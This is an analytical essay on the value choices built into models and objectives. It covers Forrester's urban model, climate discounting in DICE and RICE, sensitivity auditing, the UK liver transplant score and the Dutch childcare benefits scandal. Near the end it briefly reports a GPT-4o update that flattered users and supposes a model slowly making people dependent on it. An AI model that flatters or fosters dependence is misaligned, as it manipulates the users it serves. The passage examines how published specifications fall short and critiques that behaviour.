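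### Race as a constant

The Black share of Boston's population rose from 9% to 16% between 1960 and 1970. Restrictive covenants on property and *redlining*, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black districts, kept many Black families out of other neighbourhoods. Riots had broken out in cities across the country. A footnote in *Urban Dynamics* lists prejudice, legal restrictions and racial groupings among the influences on where people move, but folds them into a constant because they were not "dynamic variables" in the change Forrester was studying. An appendix briefly models Black migration into the city and limits on moving out to richer areas. In the model, they concentrate more underemployed people in ageing housing. As Clancy and Zaini point out, the appendix attributes the migration to "agricultural mechanization" and the limits to "rejection" by richer districts, and omits the policies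 that enforced those limits.

The omission affects the advice. Demolishing some old buildings reduces the concentration of poverty if poor people live there because the rent is low. But if they live there because lenders and covenants have shut them out of everywhere else, demolition takes homes from the people with the fewest alternatives. In that case, opening the suburbs is an obvious policy to test, but it was not among the four remedies Forrester tried.

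Forrester's colleagues did discuss values, but only after the book came out. In a 1970 memo that Clancy and Zaini found, one of those colleagues, Barney, asked who the "best" policy is best for, and named the rich, the poor, absentee landlords and stockbrokers as possible answers. He identified two values behind Forrester's recommendations, that a solution should last for decades and that it should help the underemployed move up. Writing these values down lets people dispute them. In the same memo, he treated racial discrimination as a serious problem but called the focus on it an "emotional preoccupation" that distracted from economic recovery.

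### What critics and defenders argued about

Wood traces the many hostile reviews to the book's implicit claim that only experts should decide a city's future. The lack of evidence also shocked reviewers. Aaron Fleisher, a planning professor at MIT, complained that the book didn't cite any data for the interactions it assumed. The political scientist Ida Hoos came closer to identifying the hidden values. According to Wood, she objected that Forrester judged policies desirable or undesirable without explaining why.

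In Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, the engineer William Patterson, a friendlier critic, found a problem in the model's structure. He compared the model to a heated building whose thermostat nobody has noticed. Opening a window near the thermostat turns on the heating and makes the other rooms hotter. Every variable in Forrester's city sits inside a feedback loop, and these loops counteract almost anything a government does. Patterson concluded that this resistance to change was a property of the model, and that nobody had yet shown that real cities share it.

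Douglass Lee's "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973) accused large urban models of seven sins. Lee argued that they tried to reproduce too complex a system at once and to serve too many purposes. Adding a component to refine a model usually introduced more that was unknown than known. He also objected to unspecified, hard-to-detect relationships between variables. He wanted planners to start from a particular problem and keep their models simple. His advice is good, but it would not have been enough here, because the model was already small, with nine stocks, and its most contestable choices concerned what it left out.

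Forrester's best reply to all his critics was that anyone who passes a law relies on a model, usually a vague one in the legislator's head. Building a computer model, he argued, forces people to state their assumptions so that others can dispute them. He was right about the assumptions that people state, and critics can quote the footnote on race because he printed it. But if a modeller leaves something out without ever thinking of it, critics have no equation or footnote to quote.

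The dispute reached a crisis when the US housing department paid $210,000 for a two-year study to validate the model. Alfeld (1995), in *Urban dynamics*, describes it from the modellers' side. The department's expert committee rejected any relationship that was not supported by published data or literature. When the modellers asked for alternative hypotheses to test, an official answered that the committee's failure to correct a weak hypothesis was not evidence for that hypothesis. Forrester replied that the objections were based on the practices of other kinds of modelling. The two sides argued about data rather than about what the model's users needed, and the department lost interest.

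Alfeld's account of two Massachusetts towns shows that the theory didn't determine which goal it would serve. Leaders in Lowell, where unemployment was 12%, used it to bring in jobs. Residents of Concord, an attractive suburb, used the same idea of relative attractiveness to keep people out. They bought up land that developers wanted and limited the expansion of utilities. Concord's population grew only from 15,000 to 16,500 between 1970 and 1990, while a house that had sold for $42,500 rose in value to over $300,000, partly because of general inflation. The town's objective left out newcomers, and Alfeld remarks that residents didn't find the price of stopping growth too high, particularly as only newcomers paid it.

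Clancy and Zaini say they are not questioning Forrester's personal ethics, but they conclude that erasing Black populations from the model is a more serious concern than his later, more notorious remarks on the long-term harm of food aid. City planners never adopted the model widely, so most of the harm that worries Clancy and Zaini is hypothetical. The book reached the White House, where Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, circulated it. Wood thinks Moynihan was more interested in its conclusions than in how Forrester had reached them, since the administration wanted reasons to discredit its predecessor's social programmes.

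### What a loss in a hundred years is worth

Climate economists had to put more of their values into numbers, because their models compare people who will live centuries apart. William Nordhaus developed the best known of these models, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), in the early 1990s. It simulates the world economy and the climate together. Emissions warm the planet, warming reduces output, and the program chooses how much to spend on cutting emissions so as to maximise

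$$W = \sum_t \frac{L_t\, u(c_t)}{(1+\rho)^t}$$

Here $L_t$ is the number of people alive in year $t$, $c_t$ is what each consumes, and $u$ turns consumption into well-being. The number $\rho$ is the rate at which the objective discounts well-being merely because it comes later. A second number, $\eta$, describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows at a rate $g$, the discount rate for money is approximately

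$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for rapid, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus favoured modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. The next table uses Stern's values and a typical set from Nordhaus's side. Nordhaus's rates have varied between versions of DICE.

| | $\rho$ | $\eta$ | $g$ | $r$ | Value today of 100 in a century |
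|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about 25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | about 1.2 |

At Stern's rate, spending up to 25 now to prevent a loss of 100 in a century is worthwhile, but at the other rate even 2 is too much. When Nordhaus ran DICE with Stern's near-zero discounting, the recommended carbon price for the following decade rose from roughly $35 to $360 per ton of carbon.

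Stern argued that people should not count for less just because they are born later. His 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity won't survive to receive the benefit. Nordhaus replied that a model should reflect the returns people demand when they save and invest. Money that earns 4.5% a year for a century grows about 82-fold, so investing it could leave our descendants better off than spending it on small emission cuts. That argument holds only if somebody makes the investment and passes on the proceeds.

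Nordhaus also showed that if a flaw in the climate system were going to reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards, Stern's near-zero discounting would justify giving up more than half of one year's world consumption today to remove it. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt Stern's numbers, though it seems absurd partly because the calculation adds up a loss that never ends.

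Less than half of the gap between the two rates comes from $\rho$. The rest comes from $\eta g$, which reduces the weight of future losses on the assumption that future people will be richer. If warming made them poorer, $g$ would be negative and the same term would increase the weight of their losses.

This dispute is a fairly good example of visible values, because both men published their parameters and other economists could trace the disagreement to a few of them.

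### Whose dollar counts

RICE, the regional version of DICE, contains a value judgement that attracted far less attention. The model divides the world into regions and adds up their well-being. Suppose people in one region consume 40,000 a year each, people in another consume 2,000, and $\eta$ is 1. An extra 100 then does 20 times as much good for someone in the poor region. Maximising the unweighted sum would therefore require very large transfers from rich to poor, on top of any climate policy.

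Nordhaus and his co-author Zili Yang prevented this with *Negishi weights*, which multiply each region's well-being by a number that rises with its income. In the example, the rich region gets 20 times the weight of the poor one. This cancels the difference, so a dollar of damage counts the same everywhere, and changing the present distribution of income no longer improves the program's objective.

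This can be defended, since governments negotiating over emissions are not going to equalise world incomes, and a model that assumed they would might give poor advice on the carbon price. But the economist Elizabeth Stanton pointed out that the objective is inconsistent, because it counts a loss for less when the person who suffers it is richer because they live later, but not when they are richer because they live in a different region at the same date. The poor lose by both choices. Today's poor countries get no extra weight for being poor, and their descendants get less weight because they are expected to be richer.

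A model's categories also matter. RICE used an average for each region, which hid how climate damage was divided between rich and poor. In 2015, a group led by Francis Dennig split each region into income groups and let the damage fall more heavily on the poorest. They found that this could matter as much for the best carbon price as the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus.

The two sides have since moved closer on discounting. In a survey of over 200 experts that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, more than three-quarters were comfortable with a rate of 2%, at which $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus revised the treatment of discounting and risk in the 2023 version of DICE. Its optimal policy allows less warming than in earlier versions, and its estimate of the cost of each ton of emissions is much higher.

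Governments use such models to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced DICE and two other older models with newer estimates, and published three results: $120 a ton at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the federal group responsible for the figure and told the agency to consider dropping it from federal decisions, which would in effect value the damage at zero.

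### Varying everything at once

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) is a manifesto for modellers written during the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians were presenting their policies as dictated by science. Its most technical demand is a *global sensitivity analysis*, in which modellers vary every uncertain number, equation and boundary condition together. Many studies change one assumption at a time, which can miss a great deal.

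The valley's two policies from the section on stocks and flows show why. The first sends nearly all the water to the farms, and the second keeps the fishery alive. The table shows which policy wins and by how much.

| | No discounting | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-year horizon | Fishery policy, by 12 | Fishery policy, by 0.9 |
| 10-year horizon | Fishery policy, by 6 | Farm policy, by 1.1 |

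An analyst who starts at the top left and changes one assumption at a time will report that the fishery policy always wins, but changing both together reverses the result. Saltelli and colleagues cite a real case in which estimates of how much land the world will irrigate varied more than fivefold once analysts combined the uncertainties about population, the spread of irrigation and the link between them. By contrast, the modellers who forecast 510,000 British deaths from an unchecked pandemic had varied only one parameter and got a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

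The method has two weaknesses when the assumption is a value. It can vary only what the model contains, so more runs would not have added suburbs or redlining to Forrester's model of a city. Analysts who use it may also treat a moral disagreement as a measurement error. Averaging the results for discount rates of 1.4% and 4.5% produces a compromise that neither Stern nor Nordhaus has defended. Reporting a separate result for each rate, as the Environmental Protection Agency did, lets readers see the choice.

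*Sensitivity auditing*, which Saltelli and others developed in the years before the manifesto, examines some of what the numbers don't show. An auditor asks who commissioned the model and why, looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether anyone has exaggerated or understated uncertainty to suit a conclusion, and asks whether the modellers chose the right question. Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres had already applied this kind of scrutiny to Stern's review in 2010. They argued that its sensitivity analysis could not support its conclusions, and that the uncertainties were too large to settle the dispute in favour of Nordhaus's side either.

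The manifesto raises the same concerns. It warns that terms such as "cost–benefit" and "expected utility" sound precise but presuppose a view of what matters, and that putting a price on a statistical life can make a political decision look technical. It also repeats Lee's warning about size. A US model of the risks of burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain had 286 sub-models, but one key variable, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to disclose their values, involve stakeholders and write plain-language versions, not to make models free of politics. They name flood forecasting and fisheries management as fields where this has happened.

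Disclosure depends on social norms and on somebody reading the result. A water authority that likes its model's answer has little reason to commission an audit. Clancy and Zaini would prefer firmer rules. They note that lawyers and human-subjects researchers follow set procedures, while the ethics of a simulation still depend largely on the modeller's character.

Rival models are harder to ignore, because someone has to explain why their answers differ. But they expose a value judgment only if they differ on it. For years the US government estimated the social cost of carbon by averaging the results of DICE and two competitors. The three models gave different estimates of damage, but the government ran them all with the same discount rates and counted a dollar of loss equally in rich and poor countries, so agreement among their results would have revealed nothing about either choice.

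### Simulations that AI writes or learns

When a language model writes a simulator, people can read the code, so in that respect the simulator is no more opaque than Forrester's. But critics could ask Forrester why he chose to leave the suburbs outside his model's boundary, whereas there may be nobody to ask when an AI tool drops a causal link, as some of the diagram-drawing tools did.

Omissions are harder to find in simulators that learn directly from data. A neural network trained on past records to predict next year's water levels and harvests has no separate equation for each cause. If the records never included fish, nothing in the network shows that they are missing. An auditor can vary the network's inputs and see how its predictions change, but can't test the effect of fish this way because they aren't an input.

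AI also makes the remedies much cheaper. A tool could write a version of the valley's model for each party, run thousands of combinations of assumptions overnight, and explain to the crews in ordinary language which of them turn the result against the fishery. Few residents could afford to hire a consultant to do this. But if one tool writes three apparently rival models, all three may omit the same thing. The residents can reduce this risk by listing the causes they care about before the tool writes anything, then checking each version against the list. The authority should also keep its instructions to the tool and the drafts it rejected, because there may be no other record of why the model includes or omits fish.

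## Who answers for the objective when harm arrives late

The fisher who runs the water authority's model might find a missing cause, publish a correction, and then watch the authority release the same amount of water next spring. Transparency gives her grounds for a complaint but no way to make the authority act on it. For that, the authority has to be *accountable*, which means that someone must explain the objective to the people it affects, those people must be able to question the explanation, and someone must be able to make the authority change course. Publishing a model provides only the explanation. By contrast, an appeal court can overturn a jury's verdict even though the jury gives no reasons for it.

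### How delay weakens accountability

Suppose the valley's water manager serves for four years. If she cuts the river's flow in her first spring, harvests rise throughout her term, and the first poor catch comes just after her successor takes over. He didn't choose the policy, and she has already left the job. That excuses the two managers but not the water authority, which still exists. A law can hold it responsible for its former managers' decisions.

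Several people may have shaped the objective. If consultants chose the time horizon, engineers wrote the reward, and a board approved the result, each can blame the others for the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. It helps to name one body in advance to answer for the whole objective, provided that body can order changes to every part.

Meanwhile, the policy may have altered the evidence, as lending and policing decisions do. If the crews sell their boats, there will be no catch to measure. Investigators who know how the old policy made its decisions can correct for some of this, but doing so adds uncertainty.

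Finally, nobody can observe the catch that a higher flow would have produced. The authority can blame a poor catch on drought, and the crews can't rule that out. A comparison with a similar river would help, as would choosing at random which years get a high flow. But somebody has to plan the comparison before the harm appears, and an authority that doesn't want to know the result can choose not to plan one.

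### A score that ranks liver patients

The UK's system for allocating donor livers has faced all these difficulties. Since March 2018, an algorithm has ranked most adults on the national waiting list by their *Transplant Benefit Score*. The ranking applies to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, which make up about half the supply. Local transplant centres allocate most of the rest.

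The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the NHS considered three goals: treating the sickest patients first, choosing those who would live longest after a transplant, and choosing those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. Each goal would lead to a different choice of patient. The NHS chose the third goal, which it calls benefit.

For each liver, the algorithm uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* It predicts the patient's survival with and without the transplant and takes the difference:

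$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

Here $S_{\text{with}}(t)$ is the chance of being alive after $t$ years with this liver, and $S_{\text{without}}(t)$ is the chance without a transplant. Each integral gives the expected time alive over the next five years. Time alive after that isn't counted, which matters most to people with many years ahead of them. The next table shows two hypothetical patients.

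| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 15 |
| Full gain | 37 | 14 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 |

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe another effect of the cap in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years with a transplant, so the score depends almost entirely on how long they would live without one. This means the system mostly measures patients' need for a transplant, although it was designed to measure how much they would benefit.

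A study published in 2024 applied the score to 1,808 patients from Scotland's transplant unit. The older and younger groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease, but their median results differed widely.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
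| Score | 1,317 days | 706 days |

Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to be offered a liver before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to score that high. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

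A longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares survival with and without a transplant over more than twelve years. The gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those 30 to 49, 6.3 for those 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those 70 or over. That calculation also stops at a fixed horizon, so it leaves out the youngest patients' later years. How much those years should count is a question of values that better data won't settle.

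### Predicting a wait that few people have had

The original forecast of survival without a transplant used data on patients who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system. In those years, doctors generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need, so the sickest left the waiting-list records just as their risk of dying rose. This made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians adjusted for this by reweighting the data, but the resulting estimates had wide margins of error.

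Few people wait more than two years, so the records also contain little evidence about the rest of the five-year period. When a working group updated the score, it agreed to use an estimated survival curve based partly on other registries. It also compared different versions by running 14 simulations of how they would have allocated livers in a past year, but each simulation relied on a forecast of what would have happened to people whose simulated result differed from their real one.

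The system's defenders have good evidence too. After it began, fewer people died in their first months on the waiting list, and death rates became similar across age groups. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients in each period since the launch died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. This comparison can't isolate the score's effect, because national sharing of livers began at the same time and the pandemic followed. In reply to press reports, the transplant service said 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years and another 285 through other routes. Those numbers don't show whether younger patients got a fair share.

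### Who could challenge the score

A patient group warned about the five-year cap through official channels in 2015, three years before the launch. The designers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the warning had no effect.

They also retell the story of Sarah Meredith, from a 2023 investigation by the *Financial Times*. Meredith, who was 31 and had cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the NHS about it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her doctors couldn't override the score, and she had no way to appeal. She finally saw how much age mattered by using an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who had studied the score, built with his team.

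The score was not secret, and statisticians can read its equations, but no one had to respond to Meredith's objection. The system's managers did correct other faults, some much faster than others.

| Fault | First sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An untested software change altered which patients appeared in the rankings | September 2019 | Removed after eight days |
| Cancer patients rarely received offers | By November 2019, when advisers agreed to set up a working group | New estimates in October 2022 |
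| The five-year cap undercounted younger patients' gains | Patient group's warning in 2015 | Official review in 2025 |

What the managers measured probably explains some of the difference. The working group's main results included deaths by type of disease and how often cancer patients ranked first, but not results by age. The cancer fault was also easier to recognise as a mistake, because the algorithm predicted that the same patient would live longer with cancer than without it. The age effect came from calculating the chosen objective correctly, so to fix it the managers had to reconsider the objective.

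Many groups were also involved. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) credits the Liver Advisory Group with writing the policy. The committee that used to approve it disbanded in 2020, and another group took over. A monitoring committee and the temporary working group examined the results, while senior managers made the final decisions. Patients could still send their objections to NHS Blood and Transplant, because it outlasted its committees.

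In April 2025, seven patient organisations submitted a joint response to the official review. They asked for a clear explanation of the score, a review of how it uses age, and some weight for quality of life (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). One patient described the years of waiting as existing, not living, but an objective that counts only days alive treats those years as equal to healthy ones.

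The review's draft accepted much of this, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025. The draft recommended that a new system should not use unadjusted age, should let people calculate their scores, and should include an appeals process. PSC Support was less pleased that some changes agreed earlier had been waiting for more than five years. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written studies criticising the score, so ten years after the first warning, its critics had gained real influence.

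### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Unlike liver patients, Dutch parents had a right of appeal, but for years it did not protect them. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefits fraudsters. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to help select claims for checks, and nationality was one of the model's risk factors. Amnesty International found that officials checking a high-risk claim received no explanation of why the model had selected it.

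A small error, such as a missing signature, could lead the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefits. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused a normal repayment plan. This contributed to a reinforcing loop in which suspicion created debts, debts left parents less able to defend themselves, and the money the authority recovered made its checks look successful.

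In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and one of the tax authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate parents. But the highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019, so parents could argue that officials had applied the rule wrongly, but usually not that it was too harsh. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government resigned in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office, while many parents waited years for compensation. Accountability requires repairing the harm promptly as well as holding politicians responsible.

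### Room for dissent and a record of the objective

In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz argue that developers should expect such objections and build ways to hear them. They borrow the idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options matter about equally, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, because they involve different kinds of value. Choosing between a few extra years for a 65-year-old and the chance for a 30-year-old to start a family might be an example.

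They describe three common responses, each of which relies on one kind of feedback:

- **Learning preferences** assumes that a right answer exists and that enough data about people's choices will reveal it.
- **Refusal** rejects a system because no specification could do justice to people's different values. It can stop a bad system but may not produce a better one.
- **Measuring fair outcomes** depends on what a community means by "fair", which people may dispute.

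Dobbe and colleagues want developers to use all three and to treat *dissent* as useful feedback. By dissent they mean an objection that challenges the agreed objective and doesn't fit the kinds of input the system already accepts. Meredith's complaint is an example, since no blood test or survey answer could have expressed it. Developers would also make commitments to stakeholders about how the system should work, which gives people something definite to hold them to. Dobbe and colleagues argue for this way of working but don't test it. A developer could also listen carefully to dissent and still reject it.

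In 2022, Gilbert and another group of colleagues proposed the *Reward Report*, a document based on some of these ideas. In it, developers record what a system optimises, why they chose that objective, how they expect the system to change its surroundings, and what would make them revise it. They update the report throughout the system's life and log the changes.

For the liver score, the report might include this statement: "We count five years because we lack longer data. This may undercount younger patients' gains. If their average wait exceeds that of patients over 60 by more than 100 days, the advisory group will reconsider the five-year cap within six months." A gap of 156 days would have triggered that review without a newspaper investigation.

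The proposal came with sample reports for several existing systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. These show that people can fill in the template, but not that doing so changes decisions. The liver scheme already had public methods papers and regular monitoring reports, which gives some reason to doubt that it does. A binding trigger would have added more to that scheme than another document would.

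### Reviews and appeals in law

Some laws make parts of this mandatory. Canada requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment for many automated decision systems and to review it on a schedule. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before they first use many high-risk systems, including ones that decide who receives benefits. They must also plan how to handle complaints, and they must update the assessment when circumstances change. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until December 2027.

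An assessment before launch suits harms that people can foresee. The patient group foresaw the effect of the liver cap, so an assessment could have recorded the group's warning, though the designers might still have ignored it. For slower or less obvious harms, the date of the next review matters more.

EU data protection law also lets people contest significant, fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But such an appeal usually concerns one person's result. Under a similar right, Meredith might have won only a careful recalculation of the same capped score.

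Appeals can work well when the panel is allowed to depart from the standard rule. A UK panel hears appeals for patients who don't meet the usual criteria for joining the liver transplant waiting list. Of the adults who received transplants after an appeal, 98% survived for one year and 90% for five. These figures are evidence against the fear that exceptions waste organs, though they don't prove that every exception would turn out well, because the panel selected these patients carefully.

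The evidence for compulsory disclosure is weaker. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

### Published purposes for AI models

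AI developers now publish statements of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives reasons for most of its guidance. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because its training may have given it mistaken beliefs or flawed values. OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

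Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated purpose, but they can't guarantee that training serves that purpose. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o. The rule made clear that the flattery was a failure rather than a matter of taste, but it didn't prevent it.

The flattery was easy to see in ordinary conversations, but it would be harder to notice a model slowly making people more dependent on it. Users could complain or leave, but the company writes the statement, interprets it and decides when to change it. An outside body with the power to demand evidence and order changes would make the company more accountable than a longer statement would.

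### When the best organised get the changes

The easier an objective is to revise, the more reason stakeholders have to organise. On 2 December 2026, the UK transplant service announced that children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), it acted after pressure from doctors and families, because children were waiting five times as long as adults. The old rule had put children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, unlike the rules in other Western countries. The case for change was strong, but giving more hearts to children leaves fewer for adults with heart failure, who may have had no comparable campaign.

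Liver patients aren't equally organised either. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, asked for extra points for disadvantaged groups such as its own members and for a place in the groups that will design the new system. None of the seven organisations behind the joint response specifically represents people with alcohol-related liver disease, who made up 30% of the non-cancer patients in the data for the updated score, compared with 11% for primary sclerosing cholangitis. People with alcohol-related disease may also attract less sympathy. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that younger patients found the score especially unfair because older patients' disease more often came from choices such as drinking.

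Refusing to revise the objective preserves whatever the first designers decided, so it doesn't avoid this problem. A better defence is to make revision depend less on who campaigns. The transplant service could decide in advance what would trigger a revision and apply those triggers to every large group of patients. It could choose some members of its working groups at random from the waiting list, and simulate each proposed change to show who would lose. Publishing the objections it rejects, with reasons, would make it harder to ignore people who have no charity supporting them.

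These safeguards take time, and patients die in the meantime. Narayanan and colleagues point to the redesign of the US kidney allocation system. Public participation exposed flaws and added legitimacy, but the redesign took a decade, and a far worse system stayed in place throughout. Yet changing the liver score every year would mean making four more changes before anyone knew the five-year results of the first, much as the pond operator kept ordering water before his last delivery arrived.
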